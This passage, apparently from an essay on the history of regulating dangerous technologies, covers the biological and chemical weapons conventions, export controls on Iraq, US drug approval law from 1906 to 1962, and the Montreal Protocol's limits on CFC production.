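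The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then expanded its programme. From about 1973 Biopreparat, which officially made civilian medicines and vaccines, secretly worked to turn anthrax, plague and other diseases into weapons. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Convention gave them no right to visit the plant. The dispute continued until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

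Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Similar mistrust had led the American consultants of 1946 to reject a system that relied on promises.

The Soviet programme shows that a production ban without inspections can fail for many years before anyone proves it. Inspections might not have worked either, because germs are much harder to monitor than uranium. A factory can use the same fermentation tank to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a few grams of bacteria can grow into a large stock, so an inspector can infer very little from a missing quantity. The Convention still has no inspectors. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

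### Iraq's chemical attacks and the Australia Group

Iraq started making chemical weapons on a large scale in 1981, when Iran's much larger forces threatened it with defeat. It disguised the programme as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, a good cover because pesticides require similar equipment and raw materials, and Iraqi farmers needed them. Iraq reported that the programme produced about 3,850 tonnes of mustard gas and nerve agents over ten years and that its forces used more than 101,000 chemical munitions, according to the United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006). Inspectors could not fully check these numbers because Iraq said it had destroyed the records. The CIA estimated in 1991 that Iran had suffered more than 50,000 casualties, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*.

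Iraq's chemical weapons programme depended heavily on imports. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), written by the UN commission that inspected the country, counts more than 200 foreign suppliers to its chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq imported about 95% of its precursors, the ingredients for chemical agents, and only some of the sellers knew what it wanted them for. Export controls could have restricted this supply, but no international controls covered it until the mid-1980s.

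In early 1984 a UN team found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq War, and several governments responded by requiring licences to export certain chemicals. Their rules differed, and buyers soon began looking for ways around them. Australia therefore proposed a meeting to make the rules more alike. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. They became known as the Australia Group, which now has 42 countries plus the EU, according to the group's *History*.

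The Group revived Burton's idea of controlling exports, but by then most countries had accepted a ban on use, and the Group's members license exports instead of banning them. The Australia Group's *Background Paper* explains that a government refuses a sale only when it has particular reason to fear that the buyer will divert the goods to weapons. Members have no legal obligation to one another and apply the controls through their own laws. Burton's other difficulty remains, since several developing countries have complained that the Group discriminates against them.

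Iraq later acknowledged that the controls had hurt it. According to UNMOVIC, the chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment, and the biological programme failed to buy fermentation equipment for a planned factory. But Iraq found ways around the controls:

- It switched to suppliers in countries with weak rules or none.
- It bought through chains of brokers who used false end-user certificates, the documents that name a buyer and the purpose of a sale. It obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors this way.
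- It bought more than it needed, in case supplies became harder to get.
- It took equipment for germ weapons from civilian facilities, and also used a plant built to make vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease.

After 1988 Iraq also began projects to make precursors itself. It had the phosphate rock and sulphur to do so, and only the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

It is hard to call this a success for export controls. Iraq had made only hundreds of tonnes of chemical agents by the end of 1984, so it must have made most of its 3,850 tonnes after the first controls began. The controls might have done more if governments had introduced them before Iraq built its factories. The Australia Group itself accepts that licensing cannot be a complete barrier in the long term.

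### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the general purpose criterion

Dorn notes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that earlier talks in Geneva on banning chemical weapons had failed because governments could not agree on verification. Iraq's attacks made a ban more urgent by showing that the Protocol could not protect even a fellow member. In 1987 the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to intrusive inspections. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up the American demand to keep a small stockpile and the right to retaliate. The Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997.

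Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. One member's violation does not release the others, as it could under the Geneva Protocol. Zanders reports that most countries have now withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol.

The negotiators still had to solve Burton's first difficulty, how to tell a weapon from an industrial chemical. They used the general purpose criterion, which technical committees of the League had worked out after 1925 and which also appears in the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention that the OPCW publishes, every toxic chemical and precursor is a chemical weapon unless two conditions hold. The holder must intend it for a permitted purpose, and the type and quantity must fit that purpose. (The OPCW, or Organisation for the Prohibition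 of Chemical Weapons, carries out the treaty's inspections.) The permitted purposes are:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

Phosgene was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A tank of it is legal at a plastics factory but would be a chemical weapon if an army meant to fill shells with it. Inspectors can't observe intentions, so the quantity matters as evidence. A laboratory might need a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, to test gas masks, but it would not need a tonne.

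The Chemical Weapons Convention extended control to production, but whether a chemical is banned still depends on its intended use. This lets the ban cover chemicals that nobody has yet invented, though it also means somebody has to judge what a chemical is for. The Convention deals with this much as Mill's poison register did, by making factories report what they handle.

### Schedules, thresholds and inspections

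Checking every chemical plant in the world would be impossible, so the Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to UK government guidance (2016), the schedules roughly reflect how relevant a chemical is to warfare and how much it is used in industry.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, mustard gas and the nerve agent VX. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. It may send them only to other members, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*.

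For other chemicals, a plant has to declare its activities above one yearly amount and becomes open to routine inspection above another. The Indian authority for the Convention lists the inspection levels in NACWC's *Thresholds*:

| Type of chemical | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
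| Schedule 2: precursors, including one for mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and other chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Plants making unlisted chemicals are included because many could switch to making something more dangerous. In a routine inspection, inspectors check whether the declaration is accurate and the plant's activities are consistent with the treaty.

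Routine visits only cover declared sites, which was the weakness Iraq had exploited in the nuclear system. The Convention therefore allows challenge inspections. Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected country can't refuse, although it may cover sensitive equipment. No member requested one in the first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser who found nothing would look foolish. The OPCW can also investigate alleged attacks, using a network of approved laboratories to analyse samples, as WFUNA's *OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes.

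Chemical companies helped design this system. They advised the negotiators on how plants operate and took part in trial inspections. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from around the world backed a complete ban. Iraq's purchases from their industry had embarrassed them, and few companies made any money from chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them little as long as the inspections were tolerable. The thresholds spare many small producers, and the rules on access help protect trade secrets.

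Some businesses had doubts about the treaty. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists American companies' main worries as trade secrets, legal liability, effects on trade and the cost of compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1993 that companies could reduce such problems by preparing in advance. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records a 1997 hearing at which the opening speaker called the treaty "dangerously flawed" and warned of industrial espionage. The main chemical industry association supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26.

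### Destruction and violations

The first internationally supervised destruction of chemical weapons took place in Iraq, before the Convention came into force. Between 1991 and 1994, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of 690 tonnes of chemical agents, more than 3,000 tonnes of precursors and about 38,000 filled and unfilled munitions, according to the United Nations. Iraq tried to hide part of its programme. It first claimed to have done only laboratory research on VX, then admitted in 1996 that it had made 3.9 tonnes. The inspectors uncovered this by combining suppliers' records, interviews, documents and chemical samples.

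The Convention requires countries to destroy their stocks at their own expense. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* gives the original deadline as ten years after the treaty came into force, with one possible extension. Russia and the United States, which had by far the largest stocks, missed even the extended deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared. No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal of this kind, but the figure excludes any stocks that countries hid.

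Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but it also hid a good deal. Investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces used both sarin and chlorine after Syria joined. Chlorine is on none of the schedules and is not an organic chemical, so factories don't have to declare it. The general purpose criterion made Syria's chlorine bombs illegal, but routine inspections were not designed to track chlorine. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors in, and the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine.

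The United States has also declared Iran in violation since 2018, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts*, but the public evidence is much thinner than for Syria.

Two poisonings have cast doubt on Russia's claim to have destroyed all its chemical weapons. In 2018 somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state. In 2020 laboratories found a similar agent in the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. The convention's schedules did not list Novichoks in 2018, but its general purpose criterion already banned using them to poison people. Members added them to Schedule 1 the following year.

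Since 2024 the OPCW has also found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the front line in Ukraine, without saying who used it. Police may legally buy and use CS, but soldiers may not use it as a weapon.

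## Medicines, from honest labels to approval before sale and control of trials

The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates a chemical according to what its owner intends to do with it, while American drug law at first regulated a medicine according to what its seller said about it. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned false labels and adulterated products but let companies sell almost anything else. Congress later extended control to earlier stages twice, each time after a disaster. In 1938 it required evidence of safety before a new drug could be sold, and in 1962 it extended regulation to the trials in which companies test drugs on people.

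### Policing labels

The agency that became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforced the 1906 Act. Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that it acted mainly as a police force, looking for violations after they happened. It could seek a prosecution or seize goods through a court. But the Act didn't ban harmful drugs, so the FDA had to leave a lethal medicine on sale if its label was honest and it matched its stated strength.

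Even dishonest labels were hard to punish. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only if they were "false and fraudulent", so prosecutors had to show that the seller meant to deceive. One company went on trial over Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that it sold to diabetics, and won. The weed was harmless, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die.

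In March 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an official in the new Roosevelt administration, gathered a group to write a stronger law. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft it, thought a licensing system would protect consumers much better if it could be made to work, but that Congress would never have passed one. He also doubted that anyone yet knew how to run one. The group's bill banned drugs that were dangerous when taken as directed, so the government still had to wait until a drug was on sale before it could act.

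The bill took five years to pass. Nearly every member of Congress had some affected business in his district, if only the local druggists. Makers of patent medicines fought the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once, and the Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its own control over advertising. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on poison residues. The Senate passed a version in March 1937, but the House delayed acting on it.

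### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Sulfanilamide was a new treatment for bacterial infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sent 633 shipments around the country in September. Nobody tested the mixture on animals or looked up the solvent, which medical journals had already reported to be toxic, as Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981).

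More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. They recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons, and those 6 had caused all the deaths.

The FDA could seize the medicine only because its label was false. An elixir is a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover it. The company paid a $26,000 fine for the false label, according to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*. Massengill's owner said he felt no responsibility, since there had been no error in manufacture.

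Senator Royal Copeland, who had sponsored the stalled bill, introduced a separate one on new drugs. Congress merged its main idea into the larger bill, which Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938. A company with a new drug, meaning one not generally recognised as safe, had to send the government an application containing its safety tests, the drug's composition, a description of the manufacturing process, samples and the proposed label. The government could refuse the application if the tests showed that the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe. Companies therefore had to produce evidence of safety before selling a new drug, whereas under the old law officials had to prove an offence after the sale.

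If the government did nothing, the application took effect after 60 days, or up to 180 if officials asked for more time. The Act therefore fell a little short of premarket approval, which bars the sale of a product until a regulator has accepted the evidence about it. Some proposals to license AI models before release would require this kind of approval.

The drug industry had no chokepoint like uranium. It had many manufacturers, mostly small or medium-sized, and a company could make a deadly medicine from ordinary chemicals. But the rule was enforceable because a drug company, unlike a secret weapons factory, has to sell its product openly to make much money from it.

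### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 and sold it as a sedative without a prescription. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the company's American partner, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States (WETA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026).

The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had recently joined the FDA. She thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, which prevented the application from taking effect after 60 days. The FDA was still reviewing it in November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. WETA counts 17 cases in the United States,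 while Hooper and Henderson (2024) put the number at 12.

The United States had thalidomide cases because the 1938 Act let companies give unapproved drugs to qualified experts for experiments. According to the Cato Institute, in practice nobody supervised these experiments, even the ones on people. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way.

The rule on sales had therefore worked, though perhaps narrowly. Hooper and Henderson point out that the FDA never rejected thalidomide, and they see no reason to doubt that it would eventually have approved the drug. The weak point was the exemption for experiments.

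### The 1962 amendments

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) made three main changes to the approval of new drugs.

First, companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They needed "substantial evidence", which the law defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including studies on patients. Companies had previously had no general duty to prove effectiveness, though the FDA had given it some weight. The agency's commissioner, George Larrick, testified in 1964 that if the FDA had used the dictionary meaning of "safety", it would have had to take insulin off the market.

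Second, a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the government had not responded to its application. The company had to wait for approval, and the government had 180 days either to approve the application or to offer the company a hearing.

The third change extended regulation to development itself by letting the government require companies to submit results from animal and other preliminary tests before giving a drug to any person. Investigators had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless they judged that doing so was not feasible or was against the patient's interests, an exception that gave doctors wide discretion.

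The FDA used these powers to write its investigational new drug rules. Under the current version, a company files its plan for a trial and may start 30 days later unless the FDA objects. The 1938 rule on sales worked in much the same way, letting a company sell a new drug if the FDA did not object.

| Stage | 1906 | 1938 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on people | No rule | Exemption for qualified experts | Preliminary tests first, records, consent with exceptions |
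| Manufacture | Ban on adulterated drugs | Company describes its methods for each new drug | All drugs must follow good manufacturing practice |
| First sale | No rule | Evidence of safety, with approval by silence | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, with express approval |
| After sale | Seizure or prosecution, mainly over labels | Also for drugs that are dangerous when taken as directed | Companies report problems, and the government can suspend approval at once |

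### Whether the disasters caused the laws

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) observes that scholars commonly say new regulation follows tragedy. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter disagrees in the case of American drug law. According to a review in the magazine Asterisk, his history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues that the main cause of new drug laws was the agency and its allies in Congress, who had wanted more power for years and shaped how the public understood each disaster.

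Other drug disasters had not produced laws, which supports Carpenter's argument. In 1937 the FDA's head, Walter Campbell, listed several of these disasters, including dinitrophenol, which was still killing and blinding people. The elixir deaths also got fairly little press coverage at first, according to Asterisk, and public sympathy grew only after an official report highlighted the death of a young white girl.

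Most of the 1938 Act was already in the stalled bill, and Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that Congress would pass some law. The elixir probably hastened it, but the disputes over advertising and apples still took months to settle. The new-drug rule, however, was in none of the earlier bills, and Cavers thinks the deaths could well have happened even if one of those bills had been in force. After the disaster, the Senate passed Copeland's version without debate. Carpenter says the FDA had wanted the power to approve drugs even before the elixir. That may be true, but its officials helped draft the 1933 bill and didn't ask for that power there.

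A drug bill was also pending in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought prices were too high, and he wanted to make companies license their patents to competitors after three years. Government lawyers had separately been working on their own proposals. One of them, Theodore Ellenbogen, said in an interview (*Theodore Ellenbogen*, National Library of Medicine, 1974) that his department had planned changes to the new-drug rules long before Kefauver proposed any. By the summer of 1962, the bill's passage was in doubt.

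On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market. Kefauver's staff had leaked the story to help the bill, according to Asterisk. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August and signed the amendments in October, after both houses had passed them unanimously. Congress had dropped most of Kefauver's ideas on prices. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to the shock over thalidomide rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation. The historian Richard McFadyen, who interviewed Ellenbogen, thought Congress would probably have passed nothing without that shock.

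So the leak affected the timing, but without the disaster there would have been nothing to leak. The requirement to prove effectiveness came from the earlier proposals and had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative but was very dangerous to unborn children. Critics have called this part of the law a non sequitur. The rules on trials had much more to do with the disaster. Senator Jacob Javits proposed the consent requirement that August, after the story broke.

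In both years, the disaster revived a stalled bill and led to a control at an earlier stage than first proposed. In WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter himself says that all sorts of crises happen, but that a new law needs both a crisis and an agency that people already trust.

### The dispute over delay

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known criticism of the 1962 amendments in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient nobody had marketed before. American companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used earlier market trends to estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, and concluded that the amendments accounted for the whole fall. He thought patients lost far more by missing out on good new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones.

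Other critics complained of a "drug lag", because many new medicines reached Europe years before the United States. A regulator has reasons to be slow. If it approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and their families write to the president, as they did in 1937. People who die while a useful drug is under review usually never hear of the drug, so few people blame the regulator.

The FDA and others replied that the number of new drugs fell because researchers had already made the easier discoveries. Critics answered that the number fell much less in other countries, where rules were also getting stricter. This is a good answer to the FDA, but the timing is a problem for Peltzman's estimate. By another count, companies were introducing more than 50 new chemical entities a year at the end of the 1950s. Peltzman's average for 1959 to 1962 is 44, which suggests that, unless the two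 counts define a new drug differently, the number was already falling before the law could have had any effect.

Whether the fall in new drugs was a loss also depends on what the missing drugs were worth. The amendments were meant to keep ineffective drugs off the market, so some fall would be a sign of success. Peltzman tried to allow for this by using sales data, but a drug's sales are a poor guide to whether it works.

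Carpenter defends efficacy trials on the grounds that patients can't judge a drug by trying it. Someone who takes a pill when flu is at its worst will soon feel better whatever is in it. Without good trials, he argues, doctors would hesitate to prescribe new drugs and insurers would hesitate to pay for them. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on weak evidence, several large hospitals refused to prescribe it and its sales collapsed. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model of safety standards, regulation can also enlarge a market. Peltzman's objection could still hold, because a rule that makes approved drugs more trusted can also stop too many others.

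The delay has shrunk. In the 1980s people with AIDS and cancer demanded earlier access, and the FDA began approving some drugs with fewer trials or on indirect measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund more FDA reviewers. Asterisk's reviewer, who used to work at the FDA, says that the drug lag is gone and that the agency has recently been the fastest in the world. The reviewer also agrees, with qualifications, that the FDA has delayed treatments and made some drugs too expensive to develop.

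Faster approval has brought the opposite complaint, that the FDA is too close to the companies that pay it. In 2004 the agency was slow to act on evidence that Vioxx, an approved painkiller, was causing heart attacks and strokes. Carpenter estimates that 1% to 3% of approved new drugs later have to come off the market, and he thinks the American system is much better at examining drugs before approval than afterwards.

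## Ozone-depleting chemicals, from a ban on spray cans to limits on production

Congress tightened the drug laws after medicines had killed or maimed people, but governments had to decide whether to protect the ozone layer on the basis of a prediction. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The United States responded by banning most uses of CFCs in spray cans. Other uses kept growing, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit production.

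CFCs don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam, clean circuit boards and propel hairspray. Because they are so stable, they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks off their chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that the British scientist James Lovelock had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere.

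Lawsuits could not have deterred anyone from releasing CFCs, because a person with skin cancer could never show whose spray can was responsible. The chemical industry wanted regulators to wait until someone had measured a loss of ozone, but by then the CFCs that would cause further losses would already be in the air.

### The aerosol ban

Aerosols were an obvious place to start because they accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption in the mid-1970s, according to the Federal Register (1993), and other propellants and hand pumps could replace them cheaply. Before the government acted, Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and other companies followed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) that emissions from aerosols had fallen from 511 million pounds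 in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

In March 1978 three US federal agencies banned "non-essential" sprays containing CFCs, with exemptions for products such as some inhaled medicines and aircraft maintenance sprays. From 15 October chemical companies could no longer make CFCs for most aerosols, and two months later spray manufacturers had to stop using them. The ban cut the use of CFCs in US aerosols by about 95%.

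It had much less effect on world sales. The table adds up the sales figures for the two most common CFCs, from the UN climate secretariat's (UNFCCC) *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002).

| Use | 1976 (tonnes) | 1986 (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol propellant | 432,000 | 224,000 | −48% |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155,000 | 224,000 | +45% |
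| Closed-cell foams, such as insulation | 59,000 | 168,000 | +187% |
| Open-cell foams, such as cushions | 53,000 | 86,000 | +60% |
| Other | 52,000 | 47,000 | −9% |
| Total | 751,000 | 749,000 | 0% |

These figures leave out producers that did not report to the industry's survey, including those in the Soviet Union and China. They also omit CFC-113, a solvent that electronics companies used for cleaning. Production of CFC-113 more than doubled between 1980 and 1987, from about 104,000 to 226,000 tonnes, according to AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*.

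One problem was that most countries had not copied the American ban. The European Economic Community (EEC) still used 136,000 tonnes of the two chemicals in spray cans in 1986. But even a worldwide ban would have reduced sales only temporarily, because the other uses had grown by about 5% a year since 1976. If every CFC spray can had disappeared in 1986 and the other uses had kept growing at that rate, total sales would have returned to their 1976 level in about seven years.

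### The production cap proposed in 1980

American officials saw the problem early, and in October 1980 the EPA proposed freezing CFC production and letting companies trade permits for the limited supply. Robert Rabin, a law professor who had recently worked at the agency, explained the reasoning.

Rabin explains in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* that officials could have banned more products, but they would have had to decide which ones people could do without. They could instead have set technical standards for each industry, but no available technology would have reduced emissions from some of the biggest uses, including car air conditioners and building insulation. Such standards would also have cost about twice as much as permits for the same reduction, and inspectors would have had to visit many factories. To enforce a production cap, the EPA mainly needed accurate sales records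 from five companies. Palmer and Quinn (1981) estimated in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap* that a cap would cost the American economy at most $342 million over the decade.

A cap in one country would have achieved little, however. The United States produced only about a third of world emissions. The EPA calculated that cutting American emissions by 70% would reduce eventual ozone loss from 32% to 26% if other countries did nothing.

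Estimates of ozone loss also fell. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that emissions at the 1977 rate would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer. By 1983 it had lowered its estimates to between 2% and 4%. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had helped organise an industry alliance to oppose them, and the EPA's proposal stalled.

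### The ozone hole and the treaty

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, but didn't agree to any cuts. They also passed a resolution calling for a further agreement on CFCs (McDonald, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, 1989).

Two months later British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Scientists had expected a slow decline over many decades, and they disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was causing the loss. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, though not a scientific one. David Doniger, an American environmental lawyer, warned in 1986 of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump".

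Governments had asked for an agreement on CFCs before they knew about the ozone hole, so the hole was not the only reason for the treaty. The National Academies name the renewed growth in CFC production as one of the main reasons interest in regulation revived. The hole probably made the agreement stricter and brought it sooner.

About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Soon afterwards, scientists published aircraft measurements over Antarctica that strongly linked the ozone loss to chlorine. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 14 March 1988. The report of the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, is dated the following day. The panel confirmed the link and found that the northern hemisphere had already lost between 1.7% and 3% of its ozone.

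So governments committed themselves to cuts before anyone had settled what caused the hole. Their other reason to act was an older prediction that the damage would be slow and worldwide if production kept growing. An Australian assessment, *Chlorofluorocarbons and Halons that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1989), reports that when governments adopted the treaty, the consensus was that no damage had yet occurred and that halving CFC production would be enough.

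Both beliefs were wrong, but the negotiators had made the treaty easy to correct, much as Collingridge advised. Members had to review the evidence at least every four years, starting in 1990. A two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption of the regulated chemicals could then impose deeper cuts on all members. In June 1990 the members met in London and agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

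### How the limits worked

Most CFC pollution came from use and disposal, and less than 2% of CFCs escaped during manufacture. McDonald explains that the negotiators still chose to limit production and trade because the users were too scattered to monitor. In the United States, only seven companies made the chemicals covered by the treaty and fewer than 20 firms or individuals traded them in bulk, according to the Federal Register's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). The EPA planned to give these companies quotas based on what they had made or imported in 1986. Businesses that only used CFCs did not have to report anything.

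Unlike regulators of chemical weapons, regulators of CFCs also did not need to judge anyone's intentions, because a kilogram of CFC-12 does the same damage whether it comes from a hospital refrigerator or a can of hairspray.

The treaty limits a country's production, and separately limits its consumption, which it defines as:

Consumption = production + imports − exports

Amounts destroyed by an approved technology don't count as production. Each amount is multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much ozone it destroys compared with the same weight of CFC-11. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) gives CFC-12 a value of 1, CFC-113 a value of 0.8 and halon-1301 a value of 10. Halons are related chemicals that contain bromine and are used in fire extinguishers.

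Suppose a country had these figures in 1986, in thousands of tonnes:

| Chemical | Production | Imports | Exports | Consumption | Ozone-depleting potential | Weighted consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 80 | 1.0 | 80 |
| CFC-113 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Total | | | | | | 120 |

A 50% cut would lower its limit to 60. It could meet that limit by giving up CFC-113 completely and keeping 60,000 tonnes of CFC-12, or by keeping all its CFC-113, which counts as 40, and reducing CFC-12 to 20,000 tonnes. It would also have to cut its weighted production to 66, half the 1986 level of 132.

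The original schedule, as a share of the 1986 level, was:

| From | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | No limit |
| 1992 | 100% | 100% |
| July 1993 | 80% | 100% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 100% |

Countries could produce slightly more than the limit to supply developing countries or to take over production from another member's plants. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person could delay each step by ten years, as long as they stayed below that amount.

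The 1986 baseline favoured countries that had done little until then. The EEC consumed about 259,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 that year, more than half of it in aerosols. It could have met the 50% cut for those two chemicals by giving up spray cans. The United States had already made that change and got no credit for it.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

A limit on production could simply have moved factories to countries that hadn't signed. The Protocol therefore restricted trade with them:

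- Members had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-members within a year of the treaty coming into force.
- From 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members when calculating its own consumption. Developing-country members could not export to non-members at all.
- Members were to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those products from non-members.
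- They also had to consider restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them, which could have included televisions and computers.
- They could not give new subsidies or loans to help non-members build CFC plants.

A non-member could avoid the import bans by showing that it complied with the limits. The treaty could not come into force until at least 11 countries or regional organisations, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It came into force on schedule on 1 January 1989.

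China and India had still not joined that October. McDonald reports that they were believed to be waiting to see how much help they would get. Developing countries argued that they hadn't caused the problem, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs. In London in 1990, the richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, but they rejected compulsory licensing of the new technology. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. Pakistan has raised a similar objection to a fissile material treaty, and nobody has found a comparable way to meet it.

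### Substitutes and DuPont's change of position

DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity in the mid-1970s, and nearly a quarter of the world's. For a decade it argued that regulators should wait for better science, but in September 1986 it announced its support for a worldwide limit. In its position statement, DuPont still denied any immediate hazard, but it noted that production was back at the level of the mid-1970s. It also said that companies could introduce substitutes in volume in about five years if they had the right incentives.

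Maxwell and Briscoe attribute much of this to profit. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen faster than inflation for more than ten years. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, with fewer companies able to make them. But customers wouldn't pay those prices while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. If they are right, the aerosol ban helped bring about the treaty by giving producers less reason to defend the CFC business.

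The prospect of substitutes does not explain the timing. DuPont published its findings on possible substitutes in 1980, while it was helping to organise opposition to the EPA's cap, and it later stopped funding the research. European producers had the same long-term interest in selling substitutes, but they would accept only a limit that let production keep growing. They suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

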